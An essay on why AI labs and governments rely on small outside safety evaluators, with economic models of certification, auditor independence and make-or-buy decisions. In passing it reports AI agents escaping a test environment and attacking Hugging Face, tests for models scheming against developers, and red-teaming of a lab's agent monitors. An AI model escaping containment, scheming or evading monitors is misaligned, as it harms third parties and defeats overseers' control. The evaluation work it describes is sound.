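# Why Large AI Labs and Governments Hand Safety Work to Small Outside Groups

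## What is handed to outside groups, and five explanations for it

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, check those models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour. They hand part of this checking to organisations a small fraction of their size. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave six employees of the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's registration filing, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), gives its headcount as about 5,300 at the end of September, while Business Standard puts METR's whole staff at around 35.

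Anthropic already had people who could run safety tests in late 2024, when Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* described a member of its Frontier Red Team launching a thousand copies of a model at simulated hacking targets. Several governments have set up bodies to deal with advanced AI, and those bodies also use outside help. People disagree about why organisations with so much staff and money use outside groups, and about whether they will continue to do so as they grow.

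### Outsourcing with and without payment

An outside group is an organisation that does safety work on a lab's models or practices, or for a government, without being part of either. Outsourcing means having such a group do the work, while in-house work is done by the lab's or government's own employees. An outside group that tests a model or reviews a lab's evidence and practices is an external evaluator (OpenAI prefers "assessor"). If its staff work inside the lab, with access to internal systems and employees, it is an embedded evaluator.

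Sometimes a lab or government buys a specified piece of work from an outside group under a paid contract. With a grant, the funder supports a programme of research and leaves most of the detail to the group. The funder may not be the one who benefits. For example, METR announced support from The Audacious Project, a philanthropic scheme, in October 2024, and labs have since received reviews that donors helped to pay for.

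Much of the best-known work involves no fee. METR does not accept compensation for assessing risks from frontier systems, though companies give it access to models and free usage. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement for a six-week engagement, in which OpenAI pays Transluce nothing but covers the computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Outside groups need access to do this work, so the access is itself valuable. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that free computing and access to nonpublic models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

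### What the groups do

The most familiar task is testing a model, in which evaluators give it questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated outside tests of how long the model could work on its own, whether it deceived its overseers, whether it could plan feasible laboratory work and how well it could hack. Outside groups usually tested nearly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since some of the worst risks arise while a lab is still training a model or using it internally. Apollo is an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in the paper's conclusion, but the point about timing still holds.

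Reviewing a lab's own risk report is a different job, because the reviewer examines an argument. Anthropic writes reports on how likely its models are to sabotage its own work or other people's. For the 2025 pilot report, METR read an unredacted version and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. METR (2026) later reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text.

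Outside groups also investigate incidents. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the agents' behavior. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had a total of six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or hard to understand.

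Outside groups also do safety research, which produces methods and fixes more than judgements on a particular product. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo and OpenAI together stress-tested training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly working against their developers.

Real engagements mix these kinds of work. Transluce's pilot reviews OpenAI's internal tests and also lets Transluce run some of its own. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, which tested a safeguard more than a model. The intended readers also vary. METR publishes its reviews for people outside the lab. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will also publish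 findings. A theory about public trust explains METR's reviews much more easily than help with debugging.

### The main organisations

- METR, which the former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher Beth Barnes formed in 2022, measures what AI systems can do without human help and reviews labs' risk reports.
- Apollo Research, a UK-based group, tests models for scheming, deception and sabotage.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds tools for analysing the behaviour of AI systems and investigates incidents.
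- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, evaluates what models can do in biology.
- Redwood Research, a nonprofit, studies the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation.
- Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.
- Pattern Labs is a security specialist that has tested models for OpenAI.
- Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is working with Anthropic on model evaluations and adversarial testing.
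- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's body for testing advanced AI.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is its American counterpart.
- The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

A safety institute such as UK AISI or CAISI is an outside group to the labs, but it also has to decide whether to do a task with its own staff or have someone else do it (a make-or-buy decision). In response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British institutes alongside METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as an extra layer of validation. METR counts UK AISI among its partners and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. A lab's model can therefore go to a government body that in turn gets help from a small nonprofit.

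### Five explanations

One explanation is that independence makes findings credible. A lab profits from releasing its model, so its own assurance that the model is safe will not convince anyone who distrusts it, however many testers it hires. Outsiders also cannot read all the evidence themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to see the evidence and report reasoned conclusions.

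Another explanation is that specialists do the work better or faster. A team that tests for a single danger, on models from several companies, develops methods and comparisons that one lab's staff cannot easily match. Even a very good in-house team will overlook things, because there are so many possible tests.

Or perhaps the few people with the necessary skills happen to work in outside groups. Some researchers who could get a job at a lab prefer an organisation where they can publish freely and have no obligations to a product, and higher pay will not persuade all of them to move. A lab that wants their judgement has to work with them as outsiders.

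The least flattering explanation is that labs want to shift cost or blame. Using a nonprofit that charges no fee saves the lab money, and if something goes wrong, the lab can point to the independent review. A lab that chooses the evaluator and sets the scope can also gain a reputation for being open to scrutiny while risking little from it. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, makes a similar argument against the company's new assessments.

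Finally, governments may lack technical capacity. An agency that cannot recruit enough people able to examine a frontier model must either commission the work or leave the labs to find their own checkers. One proposal would formalise this outside checking by having a government license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria.

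All five explanations can be true at once. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists what Anthropic asks of an evaluator: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. That list draws on two of the explanations. But expertise can conflict with independence. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some lab staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal ties to lab employees. If there are few experts, a lab may have to choose between an evaluator who understands the model and one who knows nobody at the company.

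### Outside, small, and lasting

Why safety work leaves the lab is a separate question from why it goes to small groups. Outside groups can be large, as Accenture is far larger than Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of them small, tested each other's models in 2025, VentureBeat reported. A need for independence would explain hiring any of the large accounting or consulting firms, so it can't by itself explain why a nonprofit with a few dozen staff is so prominent.

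One possible explanation is that the necessary skills are scarce. Another is that a small, single-purpose group has fewer other dealings with the lab. NPR points out that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies, a potential conflict of interest that METR does not have. But being small also has a drawback, since a group that cannot work without a lab's permission is in a weak position to bargain over terms.

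Handing this work to small groups may also just be an early stage. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. This is a vendor's opinion with no study behind it, but the difference in staffing is hard to dismiss.

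Whether the reliance persists as the lab or institute gains staff, money and skill is a separate question. Labs might depend on outsiders for decades while today's small groups grow large or lose their place to consulting firms. A lab could also buy the group. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the sale had gone through, the same people might have done much the same work in-house.

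### What growth changes

"As labs grow" can refer to headcount, revenue, skill or the stakes of their work, which can grow at different rates. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that, according to the company's filing, headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while quarterly revenue rose 86-fold. Skill can grow without hiring. Anthropic says, for example, that it increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits. The stakes rise as models become more capable, regardless of headcount.

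The table shows roughly what the explanations imply for reliance on outside groups if one of these changes and the rest stay fixed. The last row refers to the government's staff, money and skill.

| Explanation | More staff | More money | More skill | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No change | No change | No change | Rises |
| Better specialists | Falls | Falls | Falls, unless the specialists improve as fast | Little change |
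| Scarce people | Falls only if the recruits have the rare skill | Falls if money can hire the people or buy the group | Falls | Rises |
| Cost or blame | Little change | Cost matters less, blame more | Little change | Rises |
| Government capacity | Falls | Falls | Falls | Rises if capacity lags behind |

The scarcity row depends on whether money can buy the skill. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite having raised substantial funds. This is good evidence that the skill is rare, but weaker evidence that the people who have it work outside the labs, since METR has trouble finding them too.

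### Reading motives from the evidence

Public statements show which reasons a lab is willing to give. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that an outside opinion on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable", as quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). He could have said this whether he wanted scrutiny or protection from criticism. Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve more weight, such as OpenAI's footnote saying that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

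Contract terms are better evidence of a lab's motives, because the lab gives something up when it signs them. A lab that wanted only skilled labour would have little reason to let outside groups publish. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings, according to Reuters, but SecureBio still needs the company's approval to publish. But the same clause can serve different motives. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A redaction that protects a trade secret may also spare the company embarrassment.

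The timing of OpenAI's November announcement suggests, at best, that political pressure played a part. ITPro mentions the announcement alongside a lawsuit that California filed against the company in the same week, and OpenAI itself cited its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. Political pressure can explain why a lab acted when it did, but it explains why the lab turned to outsiders instead of enlarging its own team only if the people applying the pressure would not have accepted the lab's word.

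Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. That small number could reflect a shortage of skill or a shortage of labs willing to give outsiders access. The history of banking or aviation can show whether outside checking lasted, but the law often requires it in those industries, and no law yet requires AI companies to use third-party evaluators. The most informative case would be a lab that could easily run a test itself and has no legal duty to involve outsiders, but still lets an outside group run the test and publish a bad result.

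## Theory of certification: why a lab's own tests do not convince others

A lab may run the best safety tests and still fail to convince outsiders, because they cannot see what it does when a test goes badly. A simple model of belief shows how much test quality matters compared with honest reporting.

Suppose the public thinks that an AI model is safe with probability p. Someone tests it and announces a pass or a fail. A safe model always passes. An unsafe model passes if the test misses the danger, which happens with probability m. If the test does find the danger, the tester may still report a pass, with probability s. The total chance that an unsafe model passes is therefore

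b = m + (1 − m)s

and Bayes' rule gives the public's belief, after a pass, that the model is safe:

p / (p + (1 − p)b)

A lab can find a danger and still report a pass without lying. It could narrow the question until the answer is reassuring, or decide that a worrying result was a fluke. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes internal pressure on labs' safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a release date.

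Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, derived a similar formula for how much a clean audit should reduce a reader's suspicion that a company's accounts contain a serious error. They also assumed that the auditor never rejects correct accounts. Their formula has m but no s, because it assumes bad accounts pass only when the auditor's tests miss the error.

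### What skill and honesty are worth

The table assumes p = 0.8. The values of m and s are illustrative, not measurements of any real lab or outside group. They represent what the public believes about the tester, so the public treats an honest lab that cannot prove its honesty the same as a dishonest one.

| Tester | m | s | b | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled lab | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.730 | 0.846 |
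| Same lab with a better test | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.706 | 0.850 |
| Same lab with a perfect test | 0 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.851 |
| Less skilled outsider | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.335 | 0.923 |
| Same outsider, dependent on the lab | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.860 |

The lab's test misses only a tenth of dangers, but a pass barely raises the public's confidence that the system is safe. Making the test five times better adds less than half a percentage point to that confidence. The outsider's test misses three times as many dangers but is still much more convincing.

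Better detection helps only if the tester reports what it detects. When the lab cuts m by one percentage point, b falls by only 1 − s points, or 0.3 here, so labs that get better at testing still need outsiders. Extra skill raises belief much more when people trust the tester. If access to the lab's tools and evidence let the outsider miss only 10% of dangers, belief after a pass would rise to 0.965. This is a good argument for having outsiders review a lab's internal evidence, as METR does with Anthropic's risk reports, as well as run their own tests.

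If dependence on the lab makes the public think that the outsider would let through half of the dangers it finds, belief falls to 0.860, and the outsider loses about four fifths of its advantage over the skilled lab.

This assumes that people distrust the lab. If they thought it would conceal fewer than about 26% of the dangers it found, a pass on the lab's own tests would convince them more than a pass from the independent outsider. A lab might earn that trust without outsiders, for example if the law punished false safety claims or if employees could safely report concealment. The model therefore predicts that demand for outsiders will continue as testing skill improves, but legal changes like these could reduce it.

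A tester's independence also matters more when the stakes are higher. Suppose the public is already 99% sure that a model is safe. A pass from the skilled lab reduces the remaining doubt from 1% to 0.73%, while a pass from the independent outsider reduces it to 0.34%. Few people choosing a chatbot would care about the difference, but it would matter a great deal if the danger were a catastrophe. Simunic and Stein likewise conclude that readers of company accounts want a more credible audit when they think an error is more likely, and when an error would cost them more.

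They also explain why managers would pay for credibility that mainly benefits other people. Lenders and shareholders who doubt the accounts charge more or refuse to invest, so managers bear some of the cost of distrust. A lab has the same incentive only to the extent that customers, insurers or governments would treat it worse without an outside check.

### Why an evaluator's other clients matter

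The model does not explain why an outsider would report honestly. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) proposes that the auditor's other clients provide the reason. It defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a problem and report it. In the notation above, this probability is (1 − m)(1 − s), or 1 − b, which is 0.27 for the skilled lab and 0.665 for the independent outsider.

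As Simunic and Stein summarise the argument, an audit costs less to perform after the first year because the auditor has learned how the client works. Auditors competing for a new client therefore bid below cost and make up the loss from later fees. The client can then pressure its auditor by threatening to leave, which would end those later profits. But an auditor that bends the rules for one client may lose the others if anyone finds out. The other clients' fees act as a "collateral bond", so an auditor with many clients risks less by offending one of them and more by cheating.

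A simplified model shows how an auditor's size affects its incentives. Suppose an auditor has n equally valuable clients. If it is strict, it loses one of them for certain. If it is lenient, it keeps that client but has a probability d of being exposed and losing all the others. Strictness is the better business decision when d(n − 1) is greater than 1. With a 10% chance of exposure, this requires at least 12 clients. With six clients, the chance of exposure has to be above 20%.

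Brundage and colleagues report that other industries typically treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees, and that evaluators of frontier AI may find these limits hard to meet. If all clients paid equally, an evaluator would need at least seven to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. Few evaluators could find that many frontier labs to test. An evaluator could also take on smaller AI companies or other kinds of work, but this would make it larger and less specialised.

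Credibility is therefore a reason to use outside evaluators, but not to prefer small ones. A big consulting firm has far more clients to lose than a nonprofit with 35 employees. It may also have other business with the lab, as Accenture does with Anthropic, but a large organisation that only did evaluations would avoid that conflict of interest as well as a small one does.

Simunic and Stein object to DeAngelo's argument, saying that nobody had shown a significant learning curve in auditing and that the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering an error is vague. In their own account, investors cannot watch an audit, so they judge it by the auditor's name.

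Some evidence suggests that reputation can outweigh the fear of losing a big client. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined how auditors treated clients of different sizes. Among companies that might be in financial distress, auditors were more likely to warn that the larger clients might not survive. In a broader sample, larger clients also had less discretion to manage their reported earnings. If auditors were protecting their biggest fees, the results should have been the opposite. These findings are less reassuring for AI than for accounting, because an AI evaluator has few clients and they can do without it.

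The bond works only if the other clients want a strict evaluator. *Contagious deregulation* studies audits of organisations that spend US federal grants. In its model, exempting some recipients from audits weakens demand, which gives auditors more reason to issue positive opinions to the rest, even when those clients misuse the money. Labs might also prefer a lenient evaluator and avoid one that had embarrassed a competitor. An evaluator with many clients would then have more to lose by being honest, which would reverse DeAngelo's conclusion.

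### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator funded by donors does not depend on the lab for money, but it still needs the lab's model. METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, so a lab cannot threaten to stop paying it, and as a nonprofit it has no owners who would profit from a lenient report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that third-party evaluators need permission from developers as well as access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that developers decide who receives access and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access.

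Access to a lab benefits an evaluator much as payment would, because it helps the evaluator attract funding and staff. Donors are likely to support a group partly because it can see what others cannot, and researchers may join it for the same reason. If the lab shut the group out, the group might soon lose some of its grants and staff, so even its donor funding would depend indirectly on the lab.

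DeAngelo's argument about sunk costs also applies to access. An embedded evaluator spends weeks learning one company's systems, and much of that knowledge is worthless if the company does not invite the evaluator back. Closer access therefore helps the evaluator find problems but also gives it more to lose by reporting them.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that paying an auditor the same amount whatever it finds is not enough, because the auditor may still think that future work or continued access depends on a favourable result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same reason why evaluators might soften their findings. Donor funding does not prevent the other problem the paper raises, that evaluators may become close to the developer's staff.

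Still, withdrawing access from a well-known evaluator is riskier for a lab than not renewing a contract with an obscure supplier. If the lab removed the evaluator's access just after a critical report, people would suspect it had something to hide. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to formally draw an adverse inference whenever a company refuses access without adequate justification. The threat of suspicion is a much weaker deterrent when the lab just does not invite the evaluator next time.

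A lab can also make an evaluator less useful without pressuring it. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers have reportedly limited evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded extremely fast results. These restrictions raise m but leave s unchanged. If an honest outsider saw so little that it missed 60% of dangers, belief after a pass would be 0.866, almost as low as for the dependent outsider. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) warn in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a lab could submit one version of a model for testing and release another, and that it could train the model on the evaluator's questions if it can see them.

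A funder worried about AI could also make an evaluator too quick to fail a model. The basic formula leaves out this possibility. Suppose the independent outsider wrongly failed 30% of safe models. After a fail, the public would still be 64% confident that the model was safe, compared with 0% under the basic formula. People who suspect an evaluator of alarmism therefore have a reason to discount a fail, even if the evaluator depends little on the lab.

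Donor funding therefore partly solves the problem. It removes the fee, but it does not justify assuming that s is as low as 0.05. If the public put s at 0.2, belief after a pass would be 0.901, still well above what the lab can achieve alone.

Some remedies deal with money and others with access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists pooled funding, rotating assignments from a list that a regulator manages, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Pooled funding does not help an evaluator that a lab can exclude. A right to publish helps more, and so does agreeing on access rights before a review begins, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends. But neither guarantees an invitation to the next review. Rotation removes the hope of a repeat invitation, but it also loses what the evaluator has learned about the lab, so it may lower s while raising m.

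### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

An honest certifier may still reveal very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers that examine sellers and then choose what to tell buyers. In a range of settings, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard.

To see why, suppose that product values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each seller knows the value of its own product but buyers do not. If the certifier publishes exact values and charges everyone the same fee, a seller will pay only if its product is worth more than the fee. The most profitable fee is 50, which half the sellers pay, so the certifier earns an average of 25 per seller. If it instead announces only which products it has examined, and buyers assume that any other product is worthless, every seller will want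 to be examined. Examined products are then worth 50 on average, so the certifier can charge every seller close to 50 and earn nearly twice as much as it would by publishing exact values. If some products were harmful, the certifier would have to screen those out, which is why it sets a minimum standard.

This does not describe METR, which charges no fee for its assessments and publishes its reasoning. It is more relevant to the private verification bodies that governments might license. If a government licensed only one and let it make a profit, the public might get a certificate that means very little.

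Labs may also prefer results that reveal little. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of two American appliance labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost. One pair of labels is weak evidence, but it fits the theory that buyers get detail when the law requires it.

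*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) shows that when producers can bribe a certifier, noisy disclosure can help keep the certifier honest by making honest certification more attractive to good producers.

Lizzeri shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but it also lets a lab shop around for a favourable report. Suppose five honest evaluators test a model, each independently missing 30% of dangers, and the lab publishes only a favourable report. An unsafe model has an 83% chance of passing at least one test. If the public knows what the lab is doing, it will put the probability that the model is safe at only 0.828 after a published pass, lower than if the lab had tested the model itself.

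AI companies already test selectively when measuring performance. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before it released Llama 4. The paper also simulates an evaluator funded partly by submission fees. In the simulation, the company best placed to fill the extra leaderboard slots gained the advantage, regardless of its approach to safety. A simulation is weak evidence about real evaluators, but this one shows that fees can distort results even when nobody pays for a particular verdict.

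### When a state institute would do

A government institute does not need a lab's money, and the law could give it access that a lab cannot withdraw. It would meet the same demand as a private outsider if it also had enough skill, could publish bad results, and the public expected it to publish them. With m = 0.15 and s = 0.05, belief after a pass would be 0.954, higher than for the independent outsider in the table. An institute that tests only by agreement with the labs is in a weaker position because, like a nonprofit, it can lose access.

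Governments also have interests. They may want their country's companies to win, want to buy the models themselves, or want to keep a dangerous capability secret. If the public therefore put the institute's s at 0.6, belief after a pass would fall to 0.858, no higher than after a pass from an outsider that depends on the lab.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight, partly because this avoids concentrating power over AI in a single institution. Several of them work for groups that would gain from such a system, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. But they also take the risk of state capture seriously, and suggest that several governments should be able to appoint and remove board members of the body that oversees the auditors.

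Different people also distrust different institutions, which is a reason to have more than one certifier. A foreign government may ignore an American institute's verdict, and a voter who dislikes the government may trust a nonprofit. If the distrusted institute and the dependent outsider both passed a model, belief would reach 0.903, provided their failures were unrelated. If both needed the same lab's permission to test, their failures would be related, and the joint pass would be weaker evidence.

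If people trusted nobody, s would be close to 1 for every tester and belief would stay at about 0.8 however good the tests were. Only evidence that people could check without trusting the tester would change their minds. Brundage and colleagues describe audits that would use secure hardware and cryptographic logs to rule out deception, but think this level of assurance is infeasible today.

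## Theory of make or buy: when growth brings safety work in-house

People who distrust a lab will want outside tests however good its own become. The other four explanations for using outside groups depend on things that growth can change, such as how many tests a lab runs, whom it can afford to hire and who takes the blame when something goes wrong. Economists have long studied this kind of choice, usually by asking why a company makes some of the things it needs and buys the rest.

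In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that companies exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out what suppliers charge and negotiate a contract for each purchase. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, under which the employee agrees to follow instructions within limits. Coase thought this mattered more for services than for goods, because the buyer of a service often cannot specify in advance exactly what it will need. For example, a lab that orders six months of biology tests may want different tests once it sees the first results.

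Managing work inside a company is also costly. Coase expected that as a company grew, its managers would make more mistakes and find each extra activity harder to organise. A company should therefore take on work until doing one more task itself would cost as much as buying it. Growth can lead a lab to do more work in-house or to buy more of it, depending on whether the cost of buying or the cost of managing rises faster.

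### Work that only one lab needs

Some tasks are riskier to buy than others. In *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) focused on specific assets, which are investments that lose much of their value outside one business relationship. No complex contract can cover everything that might happen. When something unexpected happens, a supplier that has made such an investment and a buyer that cannot easily replace the supplier may each hold out for better terms. Inside a company, a boss over both sides can settle the dispute. Williamson therefore expected companies to buy generic goods and services, and to keep work in-house when it needed specific assets and surprises could be expensive.

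A set of biology questions is fairly generic, since an evaluator can put it to any lab's model. Attacking one lab's internal monitoring is much more specific, because the evaluator has to learn systems that no other company uses. Williamson's theory implies that a lab should do that work itself to keep costs down. Yet METR did it for Anthropic in March 2026 and, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One three-week pilot does not refute the theory. But if labs make a habit of giving outsiders their most specific work, credibility will be a better explanation than lower cost.

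Labs can also make the work less specific to any one lab. Williamson notes that a buyer may redesign a product so that it needs fewer specific assets, though the product then usually performs somewhat worse. Testing a model through a standard programming interface has this effect, because the evaluator can use the same tools at every lab but sees little of the systems around the model.

The theory has good support from other industries. Williamson reports that researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests by 2006, with broadly favourable results. He also admits that people can find some transaction cost to explain any arrangement after the fact. To predict anything about AI labs, one has to say which costs rise as the labs grow, and by how much.

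### Sharing the cost of a test suite

In *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, Stigler (1951) argued that growing industries would usually hand more work to specialists. Companies in a young industry make their own unusual materials and equipment because nobody sells them. Early cotton mills, for instance, set up machine shops to build and repair their machines. Once the industry can keep a specialist busy, the specialist can do the work more cheaply by spreading its fixed costs over many customers.

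Growth can reverse a lab's decision to buy safety testing from outside, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that a test suite for biological risks costs $4M a year to maintain, plus $0.2M for each model tested, and that five labs each test four models a year. A lab that does everything itself pays $4.8M. If the labs share a specialist that charges only what it spends, each pays $0.8M for maintenance and $0.8M for testing, or $1.6M in total. Now suppose that each lab grows and runs 40 tests a year, and that giving an outsider secure access costs the lab $0.1M per test. Access would have added only $0.4M at four tests a year, but at 40 it adds $4M. Using the specialist now costs each lab $12.8M, compared with $12M for doing the work in-house.

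| Annual cost per lab | 4 tests | 40 tests |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | $4.8M | $12M |
| Shared specialist, before access costs | $1.6M | $8.8M |
| Saving before access costs | $3.2M (67%) | $3.2M (27%) |
| Secure access | $0.4M | $4M |
| Net saving from using the specialist | $2.8M | −$0.8M |

The specialist saves each lab $3.2M in both cases, because the saving comes entirely from sharing the maintenance. Access costs rise with every test, and eventually exceed it. If F is the yearly cost of maintaining the suite, N the number of labs that share it, a the access cost per test and n the number of tests per lab, the net saving is

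F(1 − 1/N) − an

With the figures above, outsourcing stops being cheaper at 32 tests per lab. If one of the five labs leaves, the other four each take on a larger share of the maintenance, and the threshold drops to 30. With only two labs, it is 20. One large lab's decision to take the work in-house can therefore push others to do the same.

In Stigler's theory, specialists benefit when the whole market grows. New labs would help a specialist by sharing its fixed costs, but if the same five labs grow, each becomes better able to pay for its own suite. Much of the disagreement about whether outsourcing will last may come from confusing these two kinds of growth.

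Stigler's own evidence was modest. In 1919, 13% of 4,635 American manufacturing companies had one plant whose product was another's raw material. By 1937 the figure was 10% of 5,625. He warned that companies with several plants had probably become more important, so integrated companies might still have produced a larger share of all output. *The vanishing hand* (Langlois, 2003) discusses an account in which the big integrated corporations of the twentieth century were a temporary departure from a longer trend towards specialisation. If that account is right, testing could move into the labs for some years and then out again.

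Later theory adds a condition that may not hold in AI. *Market size and vertical integration* (Elberfeld, 2002) confirms Stigler's prediction when companies compete and anyone can enter the market. But when entry into the supplier's market is restricted, a larger market leads to more in-house production. Entry into AI evaluation is restricted because labs decide which evaluators get access and few people have the necessary skill. The model is about ordinary suppliers, but it gives reason to doubt that growth alone will produce many new testing companies.

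Getting specialists started is another difficulty. *Entry and Vertical Disintegration* shows that companies may fail to coordinate on using a specialist even when it would be efficient. In the example, a specialist with a single client would have to charge $4.8M, the same amount the lab would spend in-house, and the lab would also have to arrange access, so no lab gains by going first. A donor who paid for the suite in its early years would solve this problem, which may help explain why specialists exist so early in the industry's history.

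Stigler argued that even a specialist with no competitors could not charge more than its customers would spend on doing the work themselves. Excluding access costs, that limit is $1.2M per test when each lab runs four tests and $0.3M when each runs 40. The specialist's own cost per test falls only from $0.4M to $0.22M, so it has much less room to raise its price above cost as its customers grow.

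### What could keep the work outside

The example assumes that maintaining the suite always costs $4M. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that test suites become less useful as models improve and as questions and answers leak into training data. Replacing them may cost more and more, since new questions have to be hard enough to distinguish between the best models. If maintenance rose to $8M, sharing it would save each lab $6.4M. With 40 tests and the same access costs, the specialist would again be cheaper, by $2.4M. Progress in AI could therefore lead labs to keep outsourcing tests even as they grow and run more of them, as long as the cost of good tests rises quickly enough.

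The burdens of giving outsiders access may also behave differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) mentions the risk that evaluators will reveal details of a model's design or carry knowledge from one company to another, and the demands on a lab's own staff. Some burdens recur with every test, while others, such as agreeing a contract or building a secure system, are mostly one-off. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends contract templates and a dedicated liaison at each lab, which would take resources to set up but reduce those needed for later reviews.

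If these measures cost $1M a year and reduced the access cost to $0.02M per test, access for 40 tests would cost $1.8M and the specialist would still save the lab $1.4M. The threshold would rise from 32 tests to 110. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that secure infrastructure can allow closer scrutiny with little loss of security, but describes a gap between what is possible and what labs have put in place. For a specialist, how quickly labs close this gap may matter more than how quickly they hire.

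The argument so far assumes that in-house and outside teams run equally good tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some developers claim they can evaluate their own models better than outsiders can, for instance because they know how to prompt a model to perform at its best. If so, an outside test may miss abilities that an in-house team would find. A growing lab can easily build up knowledge of its own model, but not a specialist's experience with other labs' models. It should therefore take over tests that rely on knowing its own model sooner than tests that rely on that wider experience.

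A contractor working for the developer could provide every saving in the example, so the specialist does not have to be independent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes such a contractor from a true third party, which has no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. The specialist could also be large, provided that its own overheads did not use up the savings.

### When a small group is faster

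Speed is a better argument for small groups. An outside team of 20 can drop a failing test, change its research question or buy a new tool after one meeting. A team of the same size inside a lab may need approval from security, legal and product managers first.

A lab might try to get the same speed by setting up or buying a small team and promising to leave it alone. Williamson explains why this rarely works. If the parent company interfered only when doing so helped, a large company should never do worse than a collection of small ones, but nothing enforces the promise. The parent controls the accounts and can claim that any intervention is necessary. The team's staff also have weaker incentives because they no longer keep the rewards of their own work, and they have to take part in the larger organisation's internal politics.

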